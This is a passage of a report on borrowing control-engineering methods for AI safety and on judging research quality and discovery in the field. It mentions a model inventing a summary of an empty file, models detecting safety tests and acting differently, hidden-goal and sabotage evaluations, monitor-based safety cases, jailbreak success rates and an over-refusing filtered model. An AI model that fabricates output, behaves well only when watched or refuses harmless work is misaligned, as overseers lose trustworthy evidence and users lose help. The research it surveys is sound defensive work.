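This guarantee depends on the equation $dx/dt = u$ being right. If the track slopes and the vehicle always moves 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, the filter lets it hit the wall after about 2.2 seconds. Someone also has to specify where the wall is, and the vehicle must be able to carry out the filter's commands. The vehicle in this example can change velocity instantly, but a car's pedals change its acceleration, so an engineer has to apply the rule twice, once to the margin and once to how fast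 the margin is changing.

### Filters on the next word

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical safety filter for conversation. If an assistant were about to tell someone to heat food in a bowl, the filter would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) built a simpler filter that checks each token (a word or part of a word) before the model adds it to the text.

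They describe the longer version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), as the first use of barrier functions for aligning language models. The text so far corresponds to the vehicle's position, and the next token to its velocity. A separate program gives the text a score $h$, which is positive if the text is acceptable. The filter removes every token that would lower the score too much:

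$$h(\text{text with the new token}) \ \ge\ \gamma\, h(\text{text so far}).$$

If the text scores 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the rule excludes any token that would bring the score below 0.2. The model then samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

They tested the filter on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using a sentiment classifier's score to make it write positive text. The prompts were 50 five-token openings from Reddit posts that the unfiltered model tended to continue negatively. Another language model rated the results for positiveness and naturalness from 0 to 1. For most settings of $\gamma$, positiveness rose from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39, and naturalness fell slightly. At $\gamma = 1$, where the score may never fall, positiveness reached 0.66, but the filter rejected about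 10,500 candidate tokens per text, and one text ended in hashtags.

Text generation fully meets one of the vehicle's conditions, known dynamics, because adding a token to a text gives exactly the text one expects. But nobody can say exactly where the boundary of acceptable text is. The classifier was trained on whole texts but had to judge fragments, so it could reject the first half of "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue propose checking several tokens at once, which takes longer. The problem is much worse for a goal like honesty than for cheerfulness, because a classifier that sees only the text often can't tell whether a statement is true.

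Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, in *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, use the filter for a more modest goal, keeping consultation and teaching chatbots on their subject. A classifier has a better chance of recognising the boundary between on-topic and off-topic text.

### Filters inside the model

Other control engineers intervene before the model chooses its next token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) treat the layers of a language model as moments in time. They assume that a controller can freely adjust the internal representation of the first token at each layer. The first token affects the last one only indirectly, as a pedal affects a car's position, so they too apply the barrier rule twice. They prove that such a controller can keep the toxicity score below a threshold, under mild conditions on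 the toxicity classifier and for almost any choice of the model's attention weights. The paper does not design the controller or report any experiments.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends this work so that the model also keeps a set distance from the threshold. In 150 simulated trials of a tiny model with two tokens, the median closest approach to the threshold rose from 0.08 with the older kind of filter to 0.34, and no trial crossed it. But two trials came closer than the set distance, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues think the likely cause is that the theorem assumes a filter that acts continuously, while a computer acts in steps. They state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and not to a deployed language model, and they leave even GPT-2, released in 2019, to future work.

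Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, tested a similar idea on real models by learning the barrier from examples. They ran each model on harmful requests, labelled its answers safe or unsafe, and recorded its hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, at every token. Small neural networks learned a function $b$ that is positive for states from safe answers and negative for the rest. During generation, the method looks for the smallest change to the model's next step that satisfies the familiar rule. If $s_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, it replaces the step $s_t - s_{t-1}$ with the closest $u$ for which

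$$\nabla b(s_t)\cdot u \ \ge\ -\alpha\, b(s_t).$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ replaces the vehicle's 0.5. The results before and after adding the filter were:

| Model | Success of nine standard attacks | Success of attacks adapted to the defence | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
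| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The filter stopped almost all of the standard attacks. Tran and colleagues had used the same attacks, with different harmful requests, to make their training examples. The filter was much less effective against adapted attacks on Gemma, and those results varied widely between runs. Three models kept nearly all their mathematical ability, but the smallest lost about half. At a stronger setting, that model refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution.

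This is useful engineering, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee available for the vehicle. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem holds only if the learned barrier captures what people mean by harmful, and that it applies to hidden states, not the text itself. The labels are also crude, because every token in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening. All four models are small and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

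Papers on the idea have begun to appear at machine learning conferences. *BarrierSteer* is on the ICLR 2026 site, and *RBCBF* was included in ICML 2026. *RBCBF* treats a harmful answer as risk that builds up over the text, and it returns to an earlier point in the text to correct the answer.

### Filters on actions

Filters make more sense for agents, language models that take actions, because people can often measure the unsafe outcome. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that the usual safeguard, refusing to act, can itself be dangerous, as when a driving agent approaching an obstacle refuses to steer and hits it.

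Their filter has a monitor, which estimates whether an action will make failure unavoidable, and a recovery policy, which takes over if so. Both come from one calculation. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to failure in state $s$, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle, or the money left in a shopper's budget. The value of a situation is the closest the system will come to failure if it does its best from then on:

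$$V = \max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure. Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a language model agent, so Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in a simulator to train a small model that estimates it.

In simulated driving, a small model trained for the task reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, did so in 39.5%, but it was given only a prompt. A filter given the exact positions of the car and obstacles succeeded in 85.2%. In a shopping task, where the agent had to bring a basket's total below 50 dollars, the trained model and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets.

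The trained filter still failed in 18.8% of driving runs. Its monitor identified only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car, so it overestimated the chance of recovery. The method used by Pandya and colleagues also requires a simulator that predicts the consequences of actions and a fixed definition of failure. Both are available when the task is to keep to a shopping budget, but not when an agent does open-ended research for a company.

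An engineering method's original guarantee is easiest to keep when a language model gives commands to a physical machine, because engineers can write equations for the machine even if they have none for the model. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that can override such commands before they reach the machine. According to the survey, however, using a language model to set the controller's parameters gives up the formal guarantees of classical methods. Keeping a robot arm out of a forbidden area also does not ensure that it is doing what its user asked.

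### The proposal for "data control"

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, explain why these methods are hard to transfer. Control theory starts from explicit equations, while an AI system's behaviour is implicit in its training data. The two fields also use the same words differently. To a control engineer, stability concerns how a system behaves over time, for instance whether it settles after a disturbance. Some AI researchers use the word to mean that a model stays accurate when the data change.

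Ullrich and colleagues propose a new field, "data control", to bridge this gap. Researchers would first define stability, robustness and sensitivity in terms general enough for any AI system, then work out what they mean for each class of system. The three classes are static systems, systems whose conditions change, and dynamic systems, whose behaviour depends on their own past. Control engineering developed in the same way, with general concepts first and specialised tests later.

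The proposal is a framework for future research and doesn't include a test that developers can run. One of its premises also fits language model agents poorly. Ullrich and colleagues write that control systems can influence their surroundings, while AI systems are mostly exposed to theirs. But an agent that edits files and sends messages does influence its surroundings, so it is more like the systems control engineers already study.

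### Training with a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into training instead of adding a filter afterwards. The system earns rewards $r_t$ and incurs costs $c_t$, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

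Researchers studied how to keep a system within set limits long before language models, for example to limit delays in a communications network. In 2017, Joshua Achiam co-developed an influential algorithm for doing this with neural networks. He later complained that AI researchers rejected other fields' safety practices.

In a common method, the developer chooses the limit and training finds a weight $\lambda$ for the cost. Training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and raises $\lambda$ whenever the average cost is over the limit. Suppose one answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2, and a more cautious one has a reward of 6 and no cost. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the first answer scores 7 and the cautious one scores 6, so training favours the first. When $\lambda$ is 1.5, the first answer's score falls to 5, so training favours the cautious one.

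This approach suits a familiar problem with chat models. Anthropic found in 2022 that training a model to be harmless could make it evasive and less helpful. In 2023, researchers at Peking University responded with Safe RLHF, which Miyaoka and Inoue list among the variants of training on human feedback. People judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. One model learned to predict helpfulness, which became the reward, and another learned to predict harm, which became the penalty. The system adjusted the weight of the penalty during training, as in the older method.

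The method works on language models, but with a weaker limit than the chemical reactor's. The reactor's temperature had to stay below the maximum at every moment, while Safe RLHF limits only the average harm across answers. If the limit allowed harm in 2% of 1,000 answers, a model could stay within it even if all twenty harmful answers went to people asking about medicine doses. The limit also covers only the harm that the cost model predicts, on prompts like those in training.

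Developers can treat helpfulness and safety as separate goals without setting a formal limit. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained a separate reward model for each, and used the safety score whenever a prompt was risky or the safety score was low. Leading developers now publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how many use such limits.

### From teaching robots to training chatbots

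Learning from human feedback is the best example of work from outside AI safety becoming central to it. Roboticists used inverse reinforcement learning, which needed a person to demonstrate the task. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, described a system in which a person instead watched a learning program and signalled approval or disapproval.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought these ideas together with neural networks in 2017. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About 900 such comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, which few of the people could have demonstrated. To turn comparisons into a reward, they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in the journal *Biometrika* in 1952:

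$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If $A$'s reward is one point higher than $B$'s, people should prefer $A$ about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the choices people made.

The method needed little change to work with pieces of text instead of the video clips. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, a form of learning from demonstration, and then trained it on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach.

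Training language models on human feedback, like training robots that way, assumes that people can judge the results. People watching a robot can usually tell whether it has done the job, but when they compare two long programs, or two summaries of a document they haven't read, they may prefer the one that merely looks better. A made-up summary, like the one Claude wrote for an empty file, could win such a comparison. Human feedback therefore works less well as models take on tasks that people find hard to check, and much current alignment research is an attempt to address this problem.

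The example of robot teaching doesn't show that outside venues are full of similar discoveries. Some steps appeared far from the AI conferences, such as the 1952 formula and Knox and Stone's system, presented at an engineering conference on learning and development. But the founding papers on inverse reinforcement learning appeared at ICML, and the 2017 paper at NeurIPS. People who already published at the core conferences did much of the work of carrying the methods over. Robot teaching was also chosen with hindsight from thousands of papers on reward learning, most of which had no such effect, so it shows that an outside topic can become central but is little help in estimating how often this happens.

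### Hazard analysis

Engineers can use hazard analysis to study how a whole system could cause harm without needing equations for the AI inside it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, distinguish a loss, which is the harm itself, from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Engineers look for hazards so that they can remove or control them before a loss occurs.

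In Nancy Leveson's version of hazard analysis, analysts first list the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask whether it could create a hazard if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or late, or lasts too long or not long enough.

Suppose a company lets a language model agent maintain its customer database. The loss to prevent is customers' records disappearing. One hazard is that the agent can change the live database when there is no recent backup. An engineer approves each change, and approving one without checking the backup is an unsafe control action. The company can remove this hazard by having the database reject all changes unless a recent backup exists. This doesn't require knowing why the agent might make a bad change, so the method carries over to language models fairly easily,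 at least for accidents.

Kroll and colleagues give an example in which testing the model alone would have missed the problem. A hospital system chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so this method underestimated how ill Black patients were. Predicting costs accurately would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

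Kroll and colleagues, like Dobbe, argue that improving a component doesn't make the system around it safe, and they apply this to alignment training, benchmarks and filters. The barrier methods also come from engineering but have the same limitation. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about disasters caused by hypothetical future AI, which many alignment researchers most want to answer.

Evaluators have applied hazard analysis to such questions anyway. The AI Security Institute's modelling of loss of control started from one of Leveson's diagrams, though *Engineering a safer world* does not report whether the exercise changed any decision at the institute. In 2025 the researcher Simon Mylius applied Leveson's method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, and identified possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Both exercises show that the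 method can produce a list of dangers for advanced AI, but neither measured whether using it made anyone safer.

### Safety cases and models that recognise a test

A safety case is an argument that uses the results of hazard analysis. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not destroy customer records", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. One smaller claim might be that a recent backup of the records always exists, supported by a log of successful restorations. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of debating whether the agent seems safe overall.

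Developers have begun to use arguments of this kind for whole models. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested whether its own and other companies' models had the skills they would need to pursue hidden goals without being noticed. None had these skills to a worrying degree, and the researchers explained how such results could support a safety case that a model is incapable of causing serious harm in this way. The same year Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of the company or its users. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed the report, agreed with that overall rating.

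These are real uses of an engineering practice, and outsiders could examine the reasoning. But an argument that a model is incapable of something stops applying when a more capable model arrives. Neither case could draw on decades of accident records, unlike a case for an aircraft. Evidence from one setting may also mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new system on the 737 MAX by citing its success on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in ways that proved fatal.

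Much of the evidence in these cases comes from tests, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its results are poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Engineers have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests and reduced the car's pollution only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later made road tests part of approval. AI developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use and build tests from real tasks. But this approach works better for emissions, because cars pollute in everyday driving, while the behaviour that most worries AI researchers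 might be very rare.

Developers can also study the model's internal state. Anthropic weakened the signals inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. This confirms that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour, and gives a rough idea of how much. The method depends on finding the right signals, which is difficult to verify.

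A safety case can rest entirely on the argument that the safeguards around a model would prevent serious harm even if the model acted against its developer. Evaluators then test the safeguards, for instance by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether monitors catch it. Engineers treat components they don't trust in the same way, and this approach makes a model's good behaviour in a test much less important. Evaluators must still anticipate what a hostile model would try, and they need a test model that can try it as well as the one they are worried about.

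## Judging the quality of unfamiliar work

A reader can't learn much about a particular paper from its citations or from where it appeared. The core venues have weaknesses, and some of the research outside them is very bad. At a few engineering conferences, a tenth or more of the papers match advertisements from companies that sell authorship. Safety researchers would have a good reason to ignore outside venues if most of the research there were bad.

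### What citation averages measure

In ETO's country table, American AI safety articles average 48.1 citations and Indian ones 13, but that difference doesn't by itself show that the American work is nearly four times as good.

Part of the gap is due to the articles' ages. India's output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, so most of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. If every article from either country gained ten citations a year, and each country's output grew at a steady rate, then at the end of 2025 the average American article would be 3.7 years old and have 37 citations, while the average Indian one would be 2.6 years old and have 26. The American average would be 1.4 times as high even though the articles were equally good.

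The real ratio is 3.7, so age is not the whole explanation. ETO also counts the articles that are highly cited for their year. About 14% of both American and Chinese safety articles qualify, even though China's average is only 35.5. The share is about 19% for Australian articles and 4% for Indian ones.

Citation averages also depend heavily on a small share of articles. Among American articles, the 14% that are highly cited receive about two-thirds of the citations.

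Some of India's remaining gap may reflect quality, but other things also affect citations. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, note that citations depend on how popular a topic is and how much people promote the work. Authors at famous laboratories have more colleagues who will read and cite them. Far more researchers could cite a paper on language models than one on reactor control. Language also matters, because databases miss citations in regional journals whose reference lists they lack. Averages differ widely even within one country. Microsoft's safety articles average 99.7 citations and IBM's average 45, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's are twice as good.

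*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations are linked to quality. The researchers drew a random sample of 101 papers from Scopus, published between 2019 and 2023, that used machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Two people read each paper, looked for nine kinds of problem, and answered 27 questions about whether someone else could reproduce the work. The correlation between citations per year and reproducibility was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. Papers with more problems had slightly fewer citations, with a correlation of −0.21. Citations were a poor guide to quality even though the papers shared one field and one language and the researchers allowed for age.

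### Paper mills and retractions

Two of the 101 papers, both cited by other researchers, contained nonsense such as "novel insects" in place of "new bugs". These "tortured phrases" usually come from software that replaces words with synonyms so that copied text will pass a plagiarism check. "Arbitrary timberland", for instance, stands for "random forest", a standard machine learning method. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) stresses that such phrases are not a sign that the author is a non-native English speaker.

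Many of these papers come from paper mills, companies that produce fake or poor papers and sell places in the author list. *Opening Pandora's box* (Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of advertisements from more than 200 social media channels and searched for the advertised titles in conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering society. The first version of the study found 1,720 matching papers, and a later version found 2,062. *创纪录的撤稿* (王方, 2026), a Chinese news report, says first authorship cost between 43 and 400 dollars.

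The suspect papers are concentrated at certain conferences. 李惠钰 (2026) reports in *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* that they made up over 10% of the papers at IEEE conferences that had published at least 25 of them, and over 20% at three. Local organisations run many of the affected conferences under contract, and the IEEE usually checks their peer review only when a problem comes to light. Of the 109 conferences with five or more suspect papers, 95 took place in India. The mills might therefore lower India's citation average a little, but these studies don't show how many of ETO's Indian safety articles came from mills.

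Across the IEEE as a whole, the problem looks much smaller. The IEEE publishes more than 350,000 conference papers a year, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*, so 2,062 papers over six years are about one in a thousand. The true number is certainly higher, because sellers delete advertisements and the study could match only titles it had collected. Even at ten times that rate, fraud would justify being careful with some IEEE conferences but not avoiding them all.

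A paper in a selective database can still be fraudulent. *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of 18,710 paper mill advertisements, includes one that guarantees the paper will appear in Scopus.

Journals have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* describes how the publisher Sage retracted more than 1,500 articles from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* after finding signs of paper mill activity. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, calculated retraction rates for journal articles in Web of Science from 2000 to 2024:

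| Subject | Retractions per 10,000 articles |
|---|---|
| Physics | 3.5 |
| All subjects | 11.8 |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 34.0 |
| Human–computer interaction, within computer science | About 900 |

About 35% of all articles on the narrow topic of AI-enhanced learning have been retracted, compared with 0.3% in electrical engineering in general. Someone looking for applied work on AI in schools therefore has much more reason to be cautious than someone reading about electrical engineering.

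Retraction rates also depend on how hard publishers look. In August 2026 the IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 suspect papers. By early November it had retracted 1,622 of them. The large machine learning conferences have few retractions partly because they have no good way to make them. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, points out that these conferences generally can't compel authors to withdraw a flawed paper and have no editorial board with the power to remove it. A low retraction rate at a core conference is therefore weak evidence that its papers are sound.

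### Weak experiments in ordinary papers

Honest papers with weak experiments are a much more common problem than fake ones. Destefanis and colleagues found only one paper in 101 with none of their nine problems, and the typical paper had four. The most relevant results for a reader were:

| Problem | Papers out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No link to code | 82 |
| Misleading measures of performance | 68 |
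| No comparison that would show the method beats guessing | 43 |
| No clear test on data kept out of training | 31 |

Accuracy is a common misleading measure. If 5% of a program's files contain bugs, a tool that labels every file "no bug" is 95% accurate but finds none of the bugs. A paper that reports 94% accuracy for a new method may therefore be describing a method that is worse than using none.

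Journal papers were easier to reproduce than conference papers, perhaps because journals allow more pages and several rounds of revision, but they were not noticeably better designed. The field as a whole showed no improvement over the five years.

These percentages come from defect prediction research, so they don't apply directly to alignment research. But many applied papers have the same form, in which someone tries several learning methods on a standard dataset and reports which scored highest. A reader should expect similar problems in those papers until someone audits alignment-relevant work.

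### Applying the same standard to the core

Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, began such an audit of alignment research itself in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie preregistered a plan to examine at least 30 papers, with two people coding each. The published pilot covers ten papers, all coded by Navaie alone. Four are about training on human feedback, three about attacking or evaluating models, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

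| What Navaie looked for | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| An open discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Tests of the worst case or against an adversary | 4 |
| Transparency about methods and materials | 1 |
| Complete reporting, including failures | 1 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

With only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie also counted verification only if the paper cited it, so the first paper on a method would score zero even if dozens of teams later reproduced it. The result shows that authors seldom arrange an outside check before publishing, but it doesn't measure how often others check the work afterwards.

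Navaie also scored eight influential papers, not chosen at random, from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles, and a second person scored three of the papers. Navaie writes that independent verification was near zero in every group, but the table gives averages of 0.75 for human feedback, 0 for evaluation, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means partly met, so the text overstates the problem. All eight papers did score 0 for structured accounts of uncertainty.

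Navaie's results show that a reader can't assume someone has checked an alignment paper just because it is well known. Neither exercise included engineering papers, so the results can't show whether core venues are better or worse than outside ones.

### Conference review and forum comments

Peer review at the core conferences is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Each submission gets three to five scores, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a statistical discussion of an experiment at ICML. If reviewers' scores for the same paper typically varied by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the average of four scores would typically be off by 0.75, so a paper that deserves a 5.5 could easily finish above one that deserves a 6.

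*Position* (2026), which proposes a system of credits for reviewers, argues that the growing number of submissions leads to less attention per paper and more variable decisions. It adds that most conferences promise every accepted paper an in-person presentation, so the size of the building limits how many they can accept. Some sound papers must therefore end up elsewhere. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes how conferences have also begun to limit who may submit, which could keep out good work by newcomers.

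Peer reviews may not have become worse. Kuznetsov and colleagues studied reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and a shared reviewing system for language conferences. They measured how much the reviews contained, how many concrete requests they included, and how closely they referred to the paper, and found no consistent decline in the median. This is good evidence against the common complaint that reviewers have stopped trying, but a reviewer can write a long, specific review and still miss a serious mistake.

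An established LessWrong user can publish a post without anyone approving it first, and readers can post objections below it within hours. In the exchange about Leveson's methods under the former physicist's post, for example, readers could judge both the objection and the answer. Journal readers usually don't see the reviewers' objections.

A reviewer for a control journal has agreed to check a paper's proof, including the dull parts, whereas nobody has to read a forum post carefully and its author can ignore any comment. Forum readers may be better at questioning whether the proof's assumptions fit a language model, but many share the author's background. Navaie describes earlier research that found the safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and cites a critic who warns that deference to status could suppress unusual ideas. Neither is evidence of how often forum comments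 catch mistakes. It seems reasonable to treat a lively comment section as useful extra scrutiny, and a post with many votes but few detailed comments as unreviewed.

### A checklist for an unfamiliar paper

A reader can learn more by asking five questions about the paper itself:

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state its assumptions? | It lists what must be true for the method to work | A guarantee with no conditions |
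| Are the baselines strong? | It compares the method with the best existing one and a simple one | It compares the method only with doing nothing |
| Is the code available? | Someone else can run the main experiment | A broken link, or "available on request" |
| Are the models current? | It tests a recent model, or explains why the model's age doesn't matter | Broad claims based on one old, small model |
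| Has anyone repeated it? | A separate team got a similar result | Only the authors have ever used it |

Navaie's method works well here. Each criterion gets 0 if absent, 1 if partly met and 2 if fully met, with the lower score in doubtful cases. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because one false assumption can make a paper useless however good its code is. The questions about models and baselines may not apply to a purely mathematical paper, for which a computer-checked proof is worth more than released code.

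A hypothetical 2026 paper in a power engineering journal, "Load-Constrained Supervision of LLM-Based Grid Dispatch", describes a language model agent that decides how to route electricity and a filter that blocks any command it predicts will overload a line. In 500 simulated tasks, the filter reduced the number in which the agent gave unsafe commands from 60 to 5, and the number the agent completed from 430 to 410. The paper has two citations and never mentions AI safety.

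The paper scores 2 on assumptions. It states that the filter receives correct readings from every line and that the agent can't alter them. A reader worried about accidents can accept this, but one worried about an agent that deceives its overseers can't. The stated assumptions still show that second reader where the method would fail.

The paper scores 0 on baselines because it compares the filter only with no filter. An obvious baseline to add is a rule that rejects any command that would push a line above 90% of its capacity. The paper deserves credit for reporting completed tasks, since a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect safety record.

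The paper scores 1 for code. The filter and simulator are public, but the data from a real grid are not. This is enough for the reader to try the simple rule. If the rule left 8 unsafe tasks and completed 412, the difference of three unsafe tasks in 500 could easily be luck, so most of the benefit would probably come from having any sensible limit rather than from the paper's method.

The paper scores 0 for current models because it tests only GPT-4o, from 2024. The filter doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it may work just as well with a newer model. But a more capable agent might find a series of commands that are each allowed but together overload a line, and the reader would have to test for that.

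**Independent repetition** scores 0 because nobody else has published a test of the filter. The reader's own run with the public simulator is a start, but it uses the authors' code and would repeat any mistake in it.

The reader now has good reason to try a simple limit on a current agent, but little reason to adopt the paper's more complicated filter. The same would be true if the paper had appeared at NeurIPS and had 200 citations.

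## How safety researchers find papers and what they miss

Safety researchers hear about new work mainly through forums, preprint servers, social media, newsletters and yearly reviews. These channels draw on one another, so a paper missing from one is likely to be missing from the others.

### Forums, social media and newsletters

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) begin their study of the AI safety community with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI and takes a job building language models. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers that others have posted to those forums, and could do this for years without opening an engineering journal.

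The founders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a conference or journal because they expected faster and more thorough peer review. Anyone can read it, but few people can post. According to Transformer, new authors must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by writing good alignment posts on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. A control engineer with a relevant result would therefore have to start as an unknown on LessWrong.

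News of preprints spreads quickly on social media. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

Newsletters narrow the selection further. Gasteiger's *AI Safety at the Frontier* selects papers every month, mostly on machine learning. One edition, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 24*, is recommended for forum readers "who might otherwise miss outside research". "Outside" here means outside the forums, since the papers come from arXiv, conferences and similar sources. A later edition, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights February 25*, adds that the focus is also on frontier models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, has a newsletter on key machine learning papers, described in its *Publications*. These newsletters suit people who work on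 language models, but a subscriber to both would see very little from control or safety engineering.

### How one yearly review finds its papers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, searches much more widely. It sorts about 800 links into research agendas, and its authors spent about two hours on each entry. A companion page, *Methodology*, lists where they looked. The table applies that list to the dispatch paper, assuming its authors are power engineers who published only in a journal in their own field.

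| Source | What the reviewers took from it | Would they find the dispatch paper? |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract | No, it isn't there and uses none of these terms |
| About 120 AI safety researchers | All their papers | No |
| The Alignment Forum and LessWrong | All Alignment Forum posts, and LessWrong posts about AI | Only if someone posted about it |
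| Four people's collections of links, including Gasteiger's | Whatever those people had noticed | Only if one of them noticed it |
| Twitter, conference pages and workshops | An informal selection | Only by luck |

The list includes no indexing database or engineering journal. The 120 named researchers are a sensible place to start, but most safety papers at the big conferences now come from people with no known link to a safety organisation. A list of established names will therefore miss many newcomers, even in the core venues.

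The reviewers know about these gaps and warn that a paper's omission is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. They asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft, then asked 50 technical safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. This is a good way to catch mistakes about known work but a poor way to find unknown work, because the checkers probably follow the same forums and newsletters as the reviewers.

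The reviewers also had trouble with search terms. They included "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". Searching for "alignment" alone returned papers on sequence alignment, which they had to remove.

### Complaints of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's social life and its research sustain each other. Forums and career advice bring in people who then write the forecasts and papers that the forums discuss. This argument explains how the community could come to read mainly its own work, but it doesn't measure how much other work the community misses.

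Many newcomers to AI safety work on interpretability. In Celia Ford's December 2025 article for Transformer, language processing researchers describe newcomers who "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article doesn't name any of these methods, so it is hard to tell how much effort has been wasted.

The complaint is about papers from core venues, which include the main language processing conferences, such as ACL and EMNLP. These papers are free to read and use much the same vocabulary as interpretability research. If newcomers miss even these, they are unlikely to find papers in a control engineering journal. Publishing an engineering paper in a core venue would therefore not guarantee it readers in AI safety.

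Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a similar problem between AI safety and AI ethics. When two groups share a venue but keep to their own agendas, one can rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. They argue that this tends to happen, but they don't count cases.

In a LessWrong discussion of David Krueger's post *Publish or perish*, a commenter gave a possible example of overlooked earlier work. Some forum users were using the mathematics of complex systems to study language models, under the name "semiotic physics", and the commenter complained that they wrote as if nobody had thought of this before. But the commenter also admitted to being unable to follow the mathematics, and so was badly placed to judge whether the work was the same as earlier research.

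The article in Transformer also describes a paper that criticised research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compared this research with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had read too much into their animals' behaviour. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect AI to be dangerous could easily make the same mistake. Somebody in AI safety might have seen this risk without knowing about the ape studies, but those studies provided a detailed record of how such errors happen.

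### Reasons for staying on the forums

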